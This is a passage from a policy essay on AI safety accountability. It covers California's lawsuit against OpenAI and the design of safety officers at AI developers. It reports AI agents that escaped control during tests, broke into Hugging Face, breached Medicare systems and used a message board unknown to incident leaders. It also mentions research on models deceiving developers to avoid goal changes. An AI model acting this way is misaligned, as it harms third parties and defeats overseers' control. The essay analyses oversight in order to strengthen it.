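In a separate complaint about SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

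### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law can let the state rely on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still play a part, but press accounts describe only claims under the two older laws. For those claims, the state does not have to prove that a critical safety incident occurred.

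California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Ignoring a sign is a different failure from missing one, because somebody must first have noticed it. OpenAI's report supports the claim that staff saw signs and misjudged them. It offers less support for Bonta's explanation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed before safety. The public record does not show why the staff on call let the test continue.

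The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report puts OpenAI's alert first. Both versions are incomplete. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, but its staff connected the alert to the attack by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had found the break-in first.

California says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an account of the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If that figure is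 right, disclosure is a larger problem than the three best-known incidents suggest.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A British bank's senior managers would have a personal duty to their regulators to volunteer the kind of information California sought, but nobody at OpenAI has a comparable duty to the state.

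OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports and to stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. Anthropic's incidents support his first point, but they don't answer the allegation that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks in advance. Four days earlier, a group of advocacy organisations had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

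No court has ruled on the state's allegations. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by OpenAI's foundation and one by its business, the penalties would total no more than $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The lawsuit may matter more for the internal documents it forces OpenAI to produce. They could show when its executives and its Safety and Security Committee first learned of the May and June warnings, and who decided to wait before telling Australia.

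## How the roles compare, and what AI developers would need for them to work

None of the seven arrangements in the table combines job security, full access to information, direct lines to both the board and the regulator, and a short deadline. The table leaves out Japan's chief reactor engineer, whose main job is to give orders rather than to report. It also leaves out swap dealers' compliance officers, who resemble fund compliance officers but have less job security and send their regulator a yearly report.

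| Role | Appointment and removal | Access to information | Board line | Regulator line | Deadline | Personal penalty | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated person ashore (shipping) | Company does both | No express right to documents | Access, but no duty to report | None | None | None | None |
| Senior manager (UK finance) | Firm appoints with regulator's approval; firm removes | Runs the activity | Depends on the post | Must volunteer what the regulator would expect to know | None fixed | Fine or ban, even without knowledge | No special job security |
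| Nuclear safety officer (Germany) | Operator does both and tells the authority | Takes part in evaluating every occurrence | Officers in similar German posts have one | Checks the plant manager's reports | "Without delay" to 10 working days | No specific penalty known | Officers in similar German posts have strong job security |
| Director or responsible officer (US nuclear) | Company does both | Company must bring them the result of its evaluation | Directors sit on the board | Must notify the NRC | 2 days after being informed | Civil penalty, but only for knowing silence | None special; employees have their own |
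| Compliance officer (US funds) | Board, including a majority of independent directors | Nobody may mislead the officer | Yearly report and private meeting | None | Yearly | Fine or ban in serious cases | Only the board can remove the officer |
| Money laundering reporting officer (UK) | Firm appoints with regulator's approval; firm removes | Firm must provide it | Usually an annual report | Must report each well-founded suspicion | As soon as practicable | Up to five years in prison | Firm must respect the officer's independence |
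| SB 53 channel | No officer required | Whatever covered employees report | Company shares reports with directors | Employees may go to the attorney general | Quarterly for directors | None; small fines for the company | Covered employees can sue over retaliation |

The roles differ mainly in whether a person is accountable for running an activity or for reporting on it. A UK senior manager can fix a failing system, so a regulator can fairly punish the manager for not fixing it, as the PRA did with Carlos Abarca. A fund's compliance officer can usually only tell the directors about a failure, so it would be fair to punish the officer for not reporting it, but not for the failure itself.

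The two duties also catch different mistakes. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about suspicious activity by agents but advised that the test could continue. A duty to report the activity might have brought in somebody who disagreed. A manager personally liable for the test would have had a reason to stop it and then investigate.

The main difference between a named officer and an internal reporting channel is that an officer can be asked to explain a lack of reports. A director could ask Steven Smith why colleagues at Sonali Bank reported few suspicions to him, but nobody has to explain why an SB 53 channel is empty. A channel can, however, bring in facts that one officer would never have come across. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert panel that Governor Newsom convened, notes that covering contractors and outsiders may strengthen accountability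 but also costs more, because developers may need additional channels and legal arrangements. British money laundering law combines some of the benefits of both by requiring every employee to report suspicions and one officer to decide what to do with them.

Employees also need to know which route to try first. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the work of the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who prefers internal reporting but thinks it reasonable to report outside the company if it does not respond. This works well for slow problems such as discrimination. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of the tests resuming, so a law for AI developers would have to set the deadline for a response in hours or days.

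### The case for a required officer

The argument for making AI developers appoint a safety officer has five premises:

1. Serious warnings exist inside the company.
2. They stop below the top.
3. An officer would see them.
4. He or she would pass them on.
5. The recipient could act.

All five conditions have to hold for the officer to make a difference. Suppose each of the first four holds in 80% of cases and the last in 40%. The officer would then help in about 16% of cases. Making any one of the first four perfect would raise this only to 20%, while doubling the last would raise it to 33%. Spending all the effort on designing the post is therefore a mistake if nobody competent will read the officer's reports.

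### Are there warnings to pass on?

The 2026 incidents only partly support the first premise. OpenAI's staff had noticed worrying behaviour before the Hugging Face break-in, but the only sign of the Medicare breach was probably in a log that nobody had read, so no employee knew of anything to report.

This will happen more often as AI agents do more of the work, because they produce far more records than people can read. Anthropic searched about 481 million records after its incidents. If a monitor flagged one in every 100,000 harmless records, it would raise about 4,800 false alarms in a search of that size. Checking them at half an hour each would take one person more than a working year.

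A safety officer therefore depends on automatic monitoring and cannot replace it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Such a rule would probably do more to make the first premise true than an officer could.

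Even when somebody sees a worrying result, experts may disagree about whether it is dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls the nature of dangerous model properties "murky and contested". For example, some experiments suggest that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed in training, but researchers disagree about whether this predicts how models will behave outside those experiments.

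Developers' own policies do not define risk clearly enough to settle what an officer would have to report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. An officer required to report "severe" risks could defend almost any decision to stay silent, but a prosecutor could just as easily challenge that decision afterwards.

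A law can avoid much of this by listing events to report instead of asking for a judgement about danger. For example, an engineer can often quickly establish whether an agent reached the internet without permission. Germany's nuclear operators report many minor events on this principle. But a list omits dangers nobody has thought of, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The officer would need some discretion to report events not on the list.

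### Do the warnings stop below the top?

A bank's chief executive cannot know what every clerk has noticed. AI developers are smaller than big banks, and some of their leaders are researchers who can read test results themselves. A sceptic could reasonably argue that a developer's leaders already know about the dangers and have decided to go ahead, so they would learn nothing new from a better reporting line.

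The public record doesn't show how often this is true, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed when its board first heard about the incidents. One clear counterexample is that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI did not know about the agents' message board, which other staff had found in May.

Sceptics of a safety officer's direct line to the board have a better case at a company whose founder controls the board. If Mark Zuckerberg knows about a risk and accepts it, telling Meta's directors may change little, because he can replace them. A direct line helps most where managers know more than the directors and the directors can overrule them.

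OpenAI's board seemed to be in that position in November 2023. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, cites reports that the directors who dismissed Sam Altman felt he had withheld important information from them, though he cautions that many details were not public. He also points out that executives may tell outside directors what they want to hear. An independent officer could correct that, but OpenAI's directors also found that they could not make the dismissal last, even though they had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. At a company where the board cannot realistically resist the founder, the officer has to rely mainly on the direct line to the regulator.

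### Would the officer see them?

People who check risks often see only what the people taking the risks choose to show them, and may not realise it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists this among the common criticisms of the three lines model. This problem occurred at Sonali Bank, where Smith let the department under review pick the files he examined.

A legal right to information would help, but it has to cover the right kind. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish four kinds:

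- structural information, such as policies and organisation charts;
- procedural information, such as internal reports and the design of safeguards;
- operational information, such as incident records, test results and interviews with staff;
- technical information, such as logs, code and monitoring systems.

An officer at OpenAI who could see only the first two would probably have missed the signs before the Hugging Face attack. But giving more people access to technical systems also gives a thief more accounts to steal. Gomez and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with tiers of access, secure rooms and time limits. Developers already have to trust many researchers with sensitive systems, so the risk from one more person is a weak reason to deny the officer access.

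It is harder to find people who would understand what they saw. Schuett noted in his 2023 paper that few candidates seem to know both AI and internal audit. He recommends that developers hire some auditors and train them in AI, and train some AI governance specialists in auditing. Regulators want the same people as developers do. Of the people who worked on or advised a November 2026 report about California's AI law, one has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

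There would be few posts to fill. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten American companies develop AI at the frontier. Each would need a team as well as an officer, but the country would not have to train thousands of people the way it did for bank compliance.

### Would the officer pass them on?

AI developers pay many senior staff partly in shares, and a safety officer paid this way has a financial interest in keeping releases on schedule. If an officer owns $5 million of shares and delaying a release would cut their value by 10%, reporting a problem that causes a delay would cost the officer $500,000. Few people would knowingly accept a catastrophe to save that sum, but most warning signs are ambiguous, and the money gives the officer a motive to believe the reassuring explanation.

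Paying the officer only in cash would remove the conflict of interest, but it would make the job less attractive in a company where colleagues are becoming rich. It would be better to defer part of the pay as a fixed sum, so that the officer gains nothing from a higher share price, and to let the board withhold that sum only if the officer hid a problem or neglected to look for one.

Even well-paid and formally independent officers can lose their independence. Schuett warns in his internal audit paper that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Managers can be slow to answer questions, or leave the auditor out of meetings where people speak openly. Rules on dismissal do not prevent this kind of pressure. The officer needs to meet privately with directors who will ask about it, and outside checks on the company also help.

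Personal liability could also make the officer a scapegoat. At Sonali Bank, Smith paid a fine but his chief executive did not. An AI safety officer would be even easier to blame, because someone searching hundreds of millions of records after an accident would probably find one that looked like a warning, and the officer would have to explain why nobody acted on it.

Officers who expect this would either report everything, as the banks do in Takáts's model, or refuse the job. The liability rule that would suit fund compliance officers would also suit an AI safety officer. Officers would be liable for hiding a problem or never looking for one, but not if they warned the board and it ignored them. An executive who rejected a warning should have to sign a written record of the reasons, so that an investigator starts with the person who had the power to act.

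### Could the recipient act?

*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, observes that a company's safety committee may meet without any record of it ever changing a decision to deploy. OpenAI's committee has unusually strong powers on paper, but the public cannot tell whether it has used them. The officer therefore needs somewhere else to send a warning, and the public bodies that could receive it have different weaknesses.

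SB 53 requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the office has little means of checking them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which models a developer is using internally, what they can do or how staff use them. Outsiders can test a public model but may not know that an internal one exists. An officer with a direct line to the regulator would be especially valuable here because the state has almost no other source of information about internal models.

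The office is gaining some expertise and may gain power. According to CalMatters, Newsom made it one of two agencies responsible for proposing changes to the state's AI laws, and the proposals include the emergency shutdown power. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California must still decide how to sort incident information by urgency and must strengthen the wider system for evaluating models. Until it does, an official with the power to shut down a model would have to rely largely on the safety officer's judgement or the company's.

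New York's AI office has no record to examine, because the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, has experience inspecting companies and dealing with designated officers, but in banking and insurance. Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states. If the states don't coordinate, an officer reporting a safety problem could have to explain it to three state governments, none of which may have enough specialists.

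The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, of which the office is part, can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the developer to reduce the model's risks or withdraw it from the market. A scientific panel can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. But the Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so the Commission's power over a model used only inside a company's California offices is doubtful. The procedures are also better suited to building a case over months than to stopping an attack the same night.

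### The federal testing centre

The obvious American recipient is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. Its job suits the role, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, described a centre that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much.

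The centre has had no permanent director for months. Collin Burns left in April within a week of starting, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. Before disclosing something sensitive to the centre, an officer would want to know who would be reading it a month later.

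The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been reporting informally to the White House. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

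Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings inconvenient for the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because a warning might reach powerful people sooner and also be easier for them to suppress.

In June the federal government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, until the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restrictions. The testing centre, CAISSI, does not have the power to do this, and in July the White House left it out of a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. A safety officer's warnings to CAISSI would also need to go to a second recipient, such as a state agency or a congressional committee, which could ask what had happened to them.

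### What researchers have proposed

The most detailed proposals adapt the three lines model. Schuett's 2022 version divides the work much as the EU Code later did. He advises against splitting final responsibility for risk among several executives and wants the chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Schuett does not claim that the model has a strong record. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% reported that their organisations used it, but he found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. But perceived risk at 37 companies is weak evidence for reorganising an AI developer. Schuett replies that companies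 should ask how to implement the model well, which is sensible but makes the model hard to prove wrong.

His later paper gives the auditor two jobs that a chief risk officer cannot easily do. The first is to tell the board how far to trust the risk officer's account of how large the risks are. The second is to receive complaints from employees, which the auditor can do because he or she is independent of management but still inside the company, where confidential information is safer. Schuett concedes that auditing would slow things down. He thinks an audit could have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4 for release, and that the delay could have been worth it.

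Gomez and colleagues look at how to make such audits practical. Testing a model directly gives the best evidence about its abilities, but it is expensive and the results go out of date quickly. Auditing who can stop a release, or how warnings reach the board, costs less, and the findings stay valid for longer. They favour an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual report like the one American fund officers write would cover about three major releases and would probably come too late to affect any of them.

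Few developers had adopted any of this by December 2025. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for the officer role, before it rewrote its policy. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point of governance would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. Since these practices already exist somewhere in the industry, it is hard to argue that they are impractical.

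Warnings could instead go to a central government office. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) considers one that would investigate tips and could pay or protect the people who sent them, as the SEC and CFTC do in finance. Such an office would help contractors and former employees who cannot use a company's channel. Centralizing tips would also give one agency a reason to hire people who can tell a serious technical warning from a workplace dispute.

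LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance, because outside verifiers that developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. An insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk, so it would want to hear from the safety officer. But an insurer cares only about losses it may have to cover. Under a policy with a $1 billion limit, a $100 billion disaster would cost the insurer no more than a $1 billion one.

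### Two workable designs

One design gives a single officer direct lines to both the board and the regulator. An independent board committee appoints the officer and sets his or her pay, and only that committee can remove the officer. If the officer is removed, the company must tell the regulator why, as the EU's new anti-money-laundering rules will require. The officer can read every log and incident record, and employees and contractors can report to him or her anonymously. The officer must send the same report to the committee and the regulator within 48 hours of learning about a listed event.

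The other design divides the work between an accountable manager and an independent officer. The manager, such as the head of research, must run agents safely and stop a test if nobody can explain an alert. The manager must also report listed events to the regulator within 48 hours. The officer, who has the same access and job security as in the first design, checks each report before the manager sends it and has a separate line to the board committee. If the two disagree about whether an event is reportable, the company must send the regulator both opinions. Germany's safety officers and Britain's nuclear safety committees already work in roughly these ways.

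The costs in the table are based on an illustrative figure of $600,000 a year per employee, slightly more than the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. The single officer has a team of ten. The split design adds four people to help the accountable manager keep records and prepare reports.

| | One officer with both lines | Accountable manager and independent officer |
|---|---|---|
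| Who can stop a test | Management, if the officer persuades it | The accountable manager |
| Who reports to the regulator | The officer | The manager, after the officer's check |
| Who reports to the board committee | The officer | The officer |
| Yearly staff cost | $6 million | $8.4 million |
| Share of revenue at a $500 million company | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Main weakness | Everything depends on one person | Each may rely on the other |

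Either design has drawbacks more serious than its expense. Engineers may speak less freely to a single officer who must report certain facts to the state. A vacancy would also cut the direct lines to the board and the regulator at once, so the company would need a deputy with the same powers from the first day. The officer could also report a dangerous test within minutes but still be unable to stop it.

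The split design avoids that last problem but creates more paperwork and more arguments. Some researchers would refuse a management job that carried personal liability, as some foreign candidates have apparently done in British finance. Sharing responsibility between two people can also make each less careful, as critics of the three lines model often warn. The law would have to make the manager liable for the test and the officer only for the quality of the check.

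The split design fits OpenAI's failure on 27 June better, because the problem was a decision to let a test run. The single officer has an advantage at a founder-controlled company, because he or she can go to the regulator without waiting for a manager who answers to the founder. A legislature could combine the two by using the split design and letting the independent officer report directly to the regulator when the manager misses the deadline.

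Either way, the regulator would need technically trained staff on duty at night and on weekends. Otherwise a report sent within 48 hours could sit unread in an inbox, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.
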